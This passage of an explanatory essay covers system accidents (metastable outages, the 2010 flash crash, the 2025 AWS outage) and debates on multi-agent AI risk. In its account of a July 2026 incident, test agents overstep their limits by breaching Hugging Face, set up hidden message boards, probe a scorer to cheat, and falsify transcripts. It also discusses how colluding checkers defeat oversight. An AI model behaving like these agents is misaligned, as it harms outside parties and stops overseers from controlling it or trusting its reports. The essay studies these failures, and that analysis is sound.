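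It is also unclear how many of the posts came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop, whereas *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a human presence and continuing disputes over how to verify agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from emergent behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database had let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Owners can also tell their agents what to post. A striking post, the kind most likely to attract attention, may therefore be a person's idea.

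The site also changed during the eight months. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of agents' social behaviour there, cites a Reuters report from March that Meta had acquired the site. A trend in the agents' behaviour could therefore reflect new rules, new owners of agents or newer models, as well as anything the agents learned from one another. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know each agent's model and instructions, or change what some agents see and compare them with the rest.

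### Outages that outlast their cause

Engineers understand the mechanism much better for metastable failures, in which a temporary problem pushes a computing service into a bad state that persists after the problem has gone. The online shop whose repeated requests could keep a payment service overloaded after a power cut was a small example.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, receives 800 new ones a second, and answers them in order of arrival. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it sends the request again, up to three times. The service receives no notice that the program has stopped waiting for the earlier copy, so it processes that copy too.

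1. **Normal operation.** The service has 200 requests a second to spare, answers arrive quickly and nobody retries.
2. **The trigger.** A fault cuts capacity to 400 requests a second for ten seconds. The queue grows, and after one second new arrivals face a wait of more than a second.
3. **Amplification.** Programs start to retry. With four copies of every request, arrivals climb from 800 to 3,200 a second. By the end of the fault, about 20,000 requests are waiting.
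4. **The fault ends.** Capacity returns to 1,000, but 3,200 requests still arrive every second. The queue keeps growing, every answer comes too late, and so every program keeps retrying.

The service is now working at full speed but isn't helping any users. If the fault had lasted only half a second, 200 requests would have been waiting, with a delay of well under a second. Nobody would have retried, and the spare capacity would have cleared the queue in one second. The same service with the same users therefore has two lasting states, and the length of the fault determines which one it ends up in.

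An engineer can predict which loads are dangerous without simulating any particular fault. After a long fault, the queue can shrink only if

new requests per second × copies of each request < capacity

With four copies of each request and a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, the service recovers by itself if it receives fewer than 250 new requests a second. Between 250 and 1,000, it can run normally for years but then fail to recover by itself from a brief disruption. Switching off retries would reduce arrivals to 800 a second and clear enough of the queue in under two minutes. Limiting retries to one for every ten new requests would prevent the problem, because arrivals could never exceed 880 a second.

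Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the general cause of metastable failures is a destabilising cycle of interactions between components that are stabilising in isolation. Retrying, for example, helps when a single message gets lost, and a queue helps when many requests arrive together. The failure occurs when the order in which the system does its work lets the cycle overcome the components' own tendency to recover. They call the cycle a metastable fault. It exists in the design before anything goes wrong, so an engineer can look for it in advance. They derive a method for predicting such failures and for building systems that tolerate the faults, and apply it to three case studies. They also point out that some metastable failures do not involve overload, so an engineer who monitors only the load would miss them.

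*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) takes a more quantitative approach to services that answer requests, combining a description of the system with measured data to build a model in which the system moves randomly between states. The eigenvalues of such a model, like those in May's stability condition, give information about how slowly the system leaves a group of states. For example, if an overloaded service had a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovering each second, it would stay overloaded for 10,000 seconds on average, or nearly three hours. An operator can use this coarse-grained prediction to estimate how long an outage is likely to last if nobody intervenes, but not to predict when a fault will start one.

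Outage records are less helpful for estimating how often a given fault leads to a metastable failure, because companies usually report only the outages that their customers noticed. The half-second fault in the example would go unreported, as would the years in which a vulnerable service happened to have no long fault. Published reports can show that the mechanism occurs in practice and how long the worst cases lasted. To estimate the risk for a particular service, its owner would also have to count the faults from which it recovered.

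## Accident investigations

Accident investigators use logs, interviews and physical evidence to reconstruct what each part did, and when, during a single event. This can explain why the event happened, whereas counting outages usually gives only a rate. According to the best-known theory to come out of such investigations, some accidents are unavoidable.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened to release pressure and then stuck open. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received a command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.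 They concluded from another instrument that the cooling system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

None of these faults was remarkable by itself. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that certain kinds of system will keep producing such combinations. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if the parts affect each other in a visible, expected order, and complex if they also affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways, for instance because two machines share a pipe. Coupling is tight if the process cannot be paused, the order of steps is fixed and there is little slack.

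| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, mines, research firms |

Perrow expected "system accidents" where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. Complex interactions let several small failures combine in a way that nobody understands in time, and tight coupling spreads the damage before anyone can step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

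Perrow thought that engineers could not design out these accidents, for two reasons. First, safety devices and backups are extra parts, which add interactions and may encourage managers to run the system harder. Second, complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central procedures that everyone follows at once. Perrow thought that no organisation could do both, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

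### High reliability and control

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other Berkeley researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, orders followed rank during routine work, but at busy times whoever had the relevant expertise made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The crew switched between central and local control as conditions changed, which answers Perrow's point about organisation.

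It does less to answer his point about interactions. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues noted that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so that trouble with one rarely affects another. The system is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling, so its record is little guide to running a system that stays tightly coupled. A good record can also mislead. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the archives of the US nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a long series of near-accidents, some of which safety devices had helped to cause.

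Leveson's own objection to Perrow starts from accidents in which no component fails. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its legs jolted as they unfolded and the software mistook the resulting signals for touchdown. The software would then have shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The jolt was normal for the legs, and the software met its written requirements. Leveson sees this as a failure of control. In her view, the designers needed a constraint that the engines stay on until the lander had landed, and some part of the system had to enforce it.

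Analysts can look for missing constraints before anything goes wrong. In Leveson's method, they first list the losses to avoid and map which person or program controls each process. For every command, they ask what would happen if the controller omitted it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for the wrong length of time. Then they work out what could lead the controller to make each of these mistakes.

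Perrow and Leveson disagree about what an analyst has to foresee. Perrow focuses on combinations of failures, and a system with 30 components that can each fail has over a billion combinations of working and failed parts. Leveson's method starts with four questions about each command in the system, so if the same system has 40 commands, the analyst starts with 160 questions. This shorter list helps only if the analyst has drawn the control structure correctly and recognises unsafe answers.

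### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered almost as fast. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from a report in which staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the market's total trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

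Fast trading firms and other intermediaries, which buy hoping to resell soon, bought the first contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Then the fast firms began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. According to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A rule based on volume cannot distinguish such trading from real demand. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have required selling about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, twelve times the firms' net purchases.

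By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to under 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

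The selling program did what its owner had set it to do. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, account by account, to find out whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The statistical relationship between holdings and price changes did not change significantly for these traders while prices fell, but it did for the slower intermediaries.

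The two groups' combined net holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts on all four days, so an analyst with data from the first three days could have forecast that they would not absorb a 75,000-contract order. The fund could not have made this coarse-grained prediction, because the exchange keeps traders' identities confidential.

The crash fits Leveson's account better than Perrow's. It involved hidden interactions in a tightly coupled system, as Perrow describes, but no component had to fail. The selling program lacked a constraint on price, and the exchange's pause was a constraint that worked within seconds, though no one had foreseen this particular order. The regulators' staff drew a similar lesson, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), that in a stressed market, automated selling that ignores price can trigger extreme movements and, by interacting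 with other trading programs, quickly drive buyers away.

How much each trader contributed is less certain. A CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010), wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, but a later academic study found that half its orders did. The official account relied partly on an early draft of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, so that paper cannot independently confirm it. The paper's data also omit orders that never led to a trade. This gap matters because in 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao, whom the 2010 report had not identified, pleaded guilty the following year.

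### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs all over the Internet lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the failure to the automation that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the Internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, or plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

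1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied and started to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans, then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address. Its check was out of date by then, and it overwrote the new plan with the old one.
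5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and left the address record empty.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Every program followed its instructions. AWS calls the defect a latent race condition, meaning a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order. It is a very good example of Perrow's point that redundancy can cause harm, since one Enactor working alone could not have overwritten another's plan. But an analyst using Leveson's questions could also find the defect. Asking what happens if an Enactor applies a plan too late leads to step 4, and programmers have known for decades that a check made before a delay may no longer hold after it. The Enactor could have repeated the check at the moment of writing, or the clean-up could have been blocked from deleting a plan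 in use. Programmers could have added either rule without foreseeing why an Enactor might be slow.

The designers had considered simultaneous updates. They made each Enactor replace a plan in a single transaction so that two Enactors could not leave a mixture of plans at one address, but they missed a closely related interaction.

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The system that manages Amazon's rentable servers had lost its regular contact with many of them and tried to restore it all at once. The attempts took so long that they expired and rejoined the queue. This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted the managing machines. New servers then started before their network settings had arrived, which made automatic health checks fail even on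 working equipment. Other automation responded by taking working capacity out of service, until engineers switched that automation off at 9:36 a.m.

Each link in this chain has a familiar form, though it is hard to imagine anyone writing out the whole chain in advance. Most of the remedies AWS announced are constraints that would apply however the next outage begins. One limits how much capacity a load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across servers) can remove when health checks fail, and another limits new work according to the length of the queue. AWS also plans to test how the server manager recovers. This supports Leveson's claim that analysis beforehand is possible. It is weaker evidence that companies will do enough of it, since AWS had strong reasons to prevent such an outage but announced these measures only afterwards.

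AWS investigated itself, and in its summary it does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow or say how often similar delays had passed without harm. Both facts would help in judging the risk.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The 2010 and 2025 events involved programs that followed fixed instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

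The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the required way, which the test's developers had not intended. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

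The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They assumed it would check how they had obtained an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so this effort did not improve the agents' scores. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

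Unlike Amazon's programs, the agents did not simply follow their design, since many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But parts of their behaviour resembled what OpenAI had trained for elsewhere. OpenAI trains some agents to work together, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that training.

Whether anyone could have foreseen the result depends on how specific the forecast had to be. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left a note for others in the shared service on 12 May. An internal team noticed message-board activity later that month. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test, which were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it,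 which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day.

Although nobody seems to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, anyone who knew what happened in May and June could have predicted that supposedly isolated agents would find each other again. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash did not realise the messages were significant. The company now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Foreseeability is also an issue in California's lawsuit against the company.

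### Interaction or shared disposition

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model. If that model was already inclined to cheat and to seek out other agents, the attack may have come from one disposition copied hundreds of times. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing for forbidden shortcuts both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Agents also repeatedly started message boards. The founder of the main July board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. However, the model was trained while the first boards existed, so its agents may have learned to start boards from them.

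Other evidence points to interaction between the agents. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent posted a result that the others could use. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gain information for the rest. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because an action would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated it as permission, so a test of that agent in isolation would have shown only the hesitation.

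The impossible tasks also contributed. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of its 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

An experimenter could separate the causes by running agents with and without the disposition, both connected and isolated, as Zhang and colleagues did with pairs of harness updates. The investigators could not do this because they could not run the main model, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either. A test that OpenAI created afterwards gives partial evidence. In that test, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. The disposition therefore depended on the components around the model.

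On this evidence, a shared disposition best explains why so many agents tried to cheat and so few refused, and interaction between the agents best explains how far they got. Tests of single agents could have revealed the cheating but would probably have underestimated the harm.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company set the period they investigated and agreed with them on seven questions. These questions allowed the investigation to describe the agents' disposition, but did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

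On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On their third, they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of activity on the board, and they substantially revised their report. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of these transcripts. The investigators found no larger falsifications but could not rule them out.

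Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if the agents had deliberately deceived them. Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. The number of agents on the board comes from messages that the investigators could trace to individual transcripts, but the finding that 97 of 100 agents joined at least partly for information about the scorer comes from an AI classification that the investigators had no time to inspect closely.

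OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, apart from removals they mention, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They worked by invitation, whereas the CFTC could obtain every E-mini trade from the exchange.

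### Hindsight, selection and coincidence

The alert of 27 June looks decisive to an investigator who knows what followed, but the staff on call did not know. OpenAI estimates that its monitors, which were not running on this test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the version in use by late August, after OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its review. The version available in early July might have done worse. A fair assessment would also count false alarms.

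Warnings written before an accident are better evidence that someone could have foreseen it, and there was one before Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, which had not reached Three Mile Island when its valve stuck. The accident on which Perrow built his theory was therefore at least partly foreseeable. Perrow could reply, consistently with his theory, that organisations of that kind will always lose some warnings among many others, but the obstacle would then be limited attention rather than a limit on what can be predicted.

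It is hard to choose between Perrow and Leveson from accident investigations alone, because they cover only systems that had accidents. Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled systems have more system accidents than others. Testing this would require comparable records from systems with all four combinations of complexity and coupling, including those that ran safely. Leveson's claim is hard to test on past accidents because someone can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented them. A proper test would have analysts write down the constraints first, then check which later accidents those constraints would have prevented.

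Separate accidents can also look like one event when they happen close together. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. If outages of this size happened independently and averaged one a week, five or more would fall in the same week by chance about once every five years.

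The failures could have a common cause even if the systems are not connected. AI tools have found so many security flaws that organisations everywhere are rushing to install patches, and a rushed patch can cause an outage. The US director of national intelligence blamed one for the National Security Agency's failure. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and nobody has publicly shown that rushed patches caused the others.

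## Arguments on whether unpredicted behaviour is a separate danger

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack attributed part of the harm to a disposition in one AI model and part to interaction between the agents. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether harm from interactions needs separate attention. It may be a different problem from harm by a component that does what it was built or trained to do, or it may be the same problem at a larger scale, which would mostly disappear if developers made the components good enough.

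### What "separate" could mean

A single component can behave in ways nobody predicted, as when a trained model finds a new way to cheat on a test, while behaviour that arises from interaction can be easy to predict. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as something nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of single components, but it also describes in advance how AI agents might disrupt an electricity market, for instance by all trading in the same direction. If someone can write such a scenario, people can foresee that kind of danger, even if nobody can tell when it will occur.

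Tacit collusion, which Darius and colleagues also include, is harder to classify. A pricing program trained to maximise profit may learn to keep its price high as long as its rivals do the same, without exchanging messages with them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, cites economic research in which algorithms learned to do this. Each program does what its owner trained it to do, but customers overpay only because the rivals' programs behave the same way.

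Some harm could remain even if every component had passed the best test that anyone could run on it alone. Spera's counterexample proves that this is logically possible, and Zhang and colleagues found actual cases among updates to an agent's harness. The disagreement is over how much of the total risk is of this kind, and whether reducing it takes work that the makers of components can't do.

### Drexler on combined services

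Drexler expected some combinations of AI services to cause "unexpected kinds" of trouble, even if each service had a bounded task. He warned that coupled services might begin to act like an agent, with aims nobody had given them. He saw no sharp line between an agent that maximises a goal and a system that merely reacts in ways selection has favoured. He therefore wanted engineers to study how to build stable, transparent systems, and researchers on agents to study what accidental agent-like behaviour would look like.

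But he considered this problem "inherently more tractable" than confining a superintelligent agent that rewrites itself and may work against the people confining it. If services stay the same between upgrades, developers can test them, notice which arrangements misbehave and stop building those. Developers also have no reason to expect an arrangement of services to hide its faults, as a hostile agent might.

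Drexler was comparing an engineering problem with a hypothetical superintelligence, so he could not measure the difference. The two problems are also harder to tell apart now than they were in 2019. His comparison depends on stable components, but an agent that saves a new memory after every task may behave differently from the version its developers tested earlier that day. The July 2026 agents also spent much of their effort finding out how a test scored them, so some assembled systems already work against their testers.

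Drexler also argued that trustworthiness can emerge from components that nobody trusts individually. Suppose ten systems check the answers of another, and each has a 50% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If their chances are independent, a deception has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of getting past all ten. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that prevents them from exposing it, the deception has at least a 10% chance of succeeding, no matter how many more checkers of the same kind are added.

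The scheme therefore fails if the checkers collude or share a weakness. Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion easier. He was writing about systems that answer questions, not agents with tools, but the list fits the July attack quite well.

| Condition that makes collusion easier | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|
| There are few participants | No: about 1,200 agents used the message board |
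| Collusion works even if some refuse | Yes: about 700 agents joined, and that was enough |
| The participants are similar | Yes: about 95% of those in the attack ran on one model |
| They decide repeatedly and can see each other's actions | Largely: agents kept using a shared board, but saw only what others posted |
| They all know that these conditions hold | Unclear |

Drexler instead recommended using many different systems, with different information and opposing roles, that keep no memory from one problem to the next. He thought developers would often choose such designs anyway because varied critics give better answers. The July test shows that developers can also do the reverse for convenience, since running hundreds of copies of one model is an easy way to test it.

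### Who coordinates the services

Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that something has to combine the services, and that this coordinator, which Ngo called an overseer, could itself be dangerous. Choosing the right services for an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would also have to carry out and monitor complex plans, so developers would probably have to train it over very long periods. Unlike a translation program, which can focus on the sentence it is translating, an overseer trained on long-term results might pursue a goal and use every other service as a means to it.

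Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. One service might propose plans, another estimate their costs and a third look for flaws. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. Kim and colleagues' results lend some support to Ngo's view on step-by-step planning, but not on work that divides easily.

But if Ngo is right, the danger is less separate than it appears. A goal-directed overseer is a component, so its developer can test it, and research on aligning single agents applies to it directly. Groups with no overseer are a harder case. Baronchelli points out in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026) that the July agents did not need a commander who knew the whole operation, because the message board let every agent use what the others discovered.

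The philosopher Christian List has argued that collectives such as companies and states are best understood as goal-directed agents. In *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) discuss with him whether this idea could explain groups of AI agents. A standard example from the theory of group decisions shows how a group can depart from its members' views. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a software update, and the rule is to release it only if it has been tested and authorised.

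| | Tested? | Authorised? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the two conditions and then apply the rule, they release an update that two of the three would have blocked. Each agent applied the rule correctly to its own beliefs. The outcome depends on the voting procedure, which somebody can change without retraining any of them. Anyone who knows the votes and the procedure can predict the outcome.

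Ngo conceded that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. He took this as a reason for technical researchers to concentrate on unified agents, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. His figures were illustrations, and the argument depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the smaller risk were 10%, the same cut would remove nine points and the priority would reverse.

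### General ability without a general agent

Tomašev and colleagues are concerned about abilities as well as behaviour. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and suggest it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not individually AGI. In their example, four agents with different tools share the work of producing a financial report that none could produce alone.

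They expect economics to favour such groups because the most advanced model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and need ways to connect them. Common standards for exchanging messages make this easier. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse, but if the cost falls close to zero, the network could become much more complex before anyone has built safeguards.

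A company that trains a single powerful model can test it before release. Nobody releases a patchwork, and it may have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities could accumulate slowly or jump when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would look for three signs:

- groups of agents complete harder tasks than before
- new collaborations produce new abilities at a faster rate
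- some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a great deal of information

Spera's theorem implies that a ban on any agent that can carry out a whole cyberattack would miss several specialised agents that could do it together. This is a strong argument against relying on tests of single agents.

The claim that general ability will appear first in groups of agents looks weaker than it did in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of delegated tasks lasting four to eight hours. Genewein and colleagues also observe that many "specialists" are one general model with different prompts. But the proposed safeguards do not depend on whether groups or single agents become general first, since several general agents can also interact badly.

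### Good agents in a bad environment

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, make a different argument, about incentives. They imagine 100 fishing boats leaving harbour. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time, given that the captains who did so had nothing to sell.

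Bariach and Law use "unruly swarm" to mean a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict, even if each agent is aligned individually. They expect this because a collection of aligned agents is not necessarily an aligned collective, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. Laws and reputations protect people who show restraint, but AI agents have few such protections so far. Bariach and Law still regard training safe agents as essential.

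In the fishing example, reckless boats can become the majority without any captain becoming less careful. Suppose owners gradually replace boats that come home empty, so that the ratio of reckless to careful boats grows by 10% a trip. If the ratio starts at 10 to 90, it reaches about 1.09 to 1 after 24 trips. A test of every captain on the first morning would have correctly found 90% of them safe.

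However, anyone who knew the earnings and the replacement policy could have predicted the change. The example therefore supports separate work on incentives, but not the claim that the outcome is unpredictable. The remedy, a large enough fine, is also familiar. If a catch is worth $1,000 and the harbour authority detects one violation in five, a fine above $5,000 makes recklessness unprofitable on average.

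The AI researcher Andrew Critch took the argument further in a 2021 essay on what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue regardless of which agents carry them out. In his main story, companies automate their management because those that wait for human decisions lose business. The automated companies gradually come to produce mostly for one another, and people can no longer follow what they do. Eventually they use up resources that humans need and machines do not. If one company withdraws, another takes over its business, so no single company drives the process or can stop it alone.

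One objection is that well-aligned systems would warn their owners, who could then agree to stop. A warning would help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to continue. Each owner might understand the danger and still lose everything by stopping first, as the careful captains lost their catch. Someone would have to make and enforce an agreement among the owners, which better agents could make easier but couldn't do for them. Critch's story is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a process could work but provides no evidence of how likely it is.

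### Four objections and their replies

Most unpredicted behaviour is harmless, and some of it is useful. Wikipedia's bots conflicted in perhaps one edit in every 20,000 to 40,000, and hardly anybody noticed. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, mentions a swarm of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI used to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. A policy that treated all unpredicted behaviour as dangerous would forbid a lot of valuable work.

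But a low rate of harm can still add up to a lot of harm. If one exchange in a million causes a loss and agents have a billion exchanges a day, there will be 1,000 losses a day. The consequences also depend on what the agents have access to. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so anyone can undo a bot's mistake. Reversing a payment or restoring a deleted database may be much harder.

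Another objection is that severe harm requires capable components. According to Baronchelli, the July agents needed an objective, useful skills, an environment with openings to exploit and a way to share information. Weaker agents could not have broken in, however many messages they exchanged. This is a good reason to watch the abilities of individual models closely, particularly for harms that require planning or finding new security flaws.

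It doesn't hold for all severe harms, though. The programs behind the crash of May 2010 and the Amazon outage were simple, but they controlled things that many people depended on.

Engineers and lawyers may also object that "emergent" is an excuse for poor design. After an accident, investigators can often name a missing check that would have prevented it, while the company may prefer to talk about mysterious collective behaviour. The suspicion is reasonable, but treating interactions as a separate problem can make the excuse harder to use. If each supplier is responsible only for its own component, nobody has a duty to look for a failure that arises only when three components interact, unless whoever connects them is given that duty.

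The last objection is the most important one for today's agents. Many of them share a model, as nearly all the July attackers did, so a developer who corrects that model corrects every copy. Tomašev and colleagues note that using copies of one model may reduce misalignment within a group, but this means only that the agents are more likely to agree with one another. They may still agree on something their owner does not want, and a flaw in the model affects every copy, just as a correction does.

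A model can also behave differently when it interacts with others. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* cites research by Douglas and colleagues in which language models could identify with a single running copy, a persona or a whole family of models. Talking with someone who held a particular theory of AI identity could change which of these a model identified with, and that affected its behaviour. The essay suggests that the July message board might have spread a swarm identity among agents, though nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI's account of the agent that hesitated to take an unauthorised action until another agent posted a go-ahead is firmer evidence that agents can influence one another.

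Aligning a shared model therefore covers much of the risk, provided the developer also trains and tests it among other agents. It does not cover the risk from other companies' agents, which will matter more as agents begin to interact across the Internet.

### Foreseeability and the California suit

Courts have long had to decide who is responsible for harm that nobody predicted. In ordinary negligence law, a defendant is usually liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person in the same position could have foreseen. The defendant need not have foreseen it personally, and the exact sequence of events need not have been foreseeable. A shopkeeper who leaves a trapdoor open can be liable when a customer falls through it, even if nobody could have predicted which customer would fall.

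The law requires owners to predict the general kind of harm but not its details, which in the terms used for assembled systems is a coarse-grained prediction. An owner who failed to predict a behaviour may have a defence, but only if the general kind of harm was unpredictable. An owner who could not have computed what a group of agents would do next might still have known that the agents could reach other people's computers.

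On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. The state still has to prove these allegations.

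The complaint further alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". The two allegations are compatible. An owner who knows that a dog is erratic can't predict which visitor it will bite, but can foresee a bite and has more reason to keep the gate shut. If the state can prove that OpenAI knew its models were erratic and capable of cyberattacks, their unpredictability will strengthen the case against the company.

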